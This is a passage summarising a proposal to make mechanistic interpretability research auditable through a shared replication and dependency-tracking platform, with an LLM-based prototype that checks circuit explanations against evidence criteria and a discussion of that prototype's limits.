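In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) start from the dispute over algebra networks. They argue that much of the useful checking happens outside papers, in forum comments, chat servers and private messages, where most readers never find it. For example, the causal-scrubbing results for the indirect-object circuit appeared in an online comment.

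They propose a shared platform where researchers can post replications, failed attempts and partial results at any time, and where recurring lessons become guidelines that can be revised. The platform would also record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. If someone showed that an experiment was faulty, the platform would warn everyone following a claim that depends on it.

Unlike the other two proposals, this one can take account of rival explanations that turn up after publication, often years later. A form that authors complete at submission can't include them. Getting people to take part is difficult because checking other people's work earns little credit. Lan and colleagues hope that public profiles of reviews and partial contributions would change that. They say that the platform has no users yet and that they haven't tested the approach. They also warn that passing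 a checklist can make a study seem more rigorous than it is.

Their own prototype shows how that could happen. A language model checks a written explanation of a circuit for evidence on ten points, including sufficiency, necessity and null baselines. A sample explanation of an indirect-object circuit passed eight. The two it failed were repeating the search from different starting points and exploring ties when removing components, both of which might have revealed other circuits that fit equally well. Those flags are helpful, but the tool has only the text, so it can't tell whether a reported control was run properly or at all. When MechEvalAgent's evaluator was restricted to reading, without running any code, its agreement with human experts fell from above 80% to about 45%. An automated audit of written claims would need access to the experiments before anyone relied on its verdicts.
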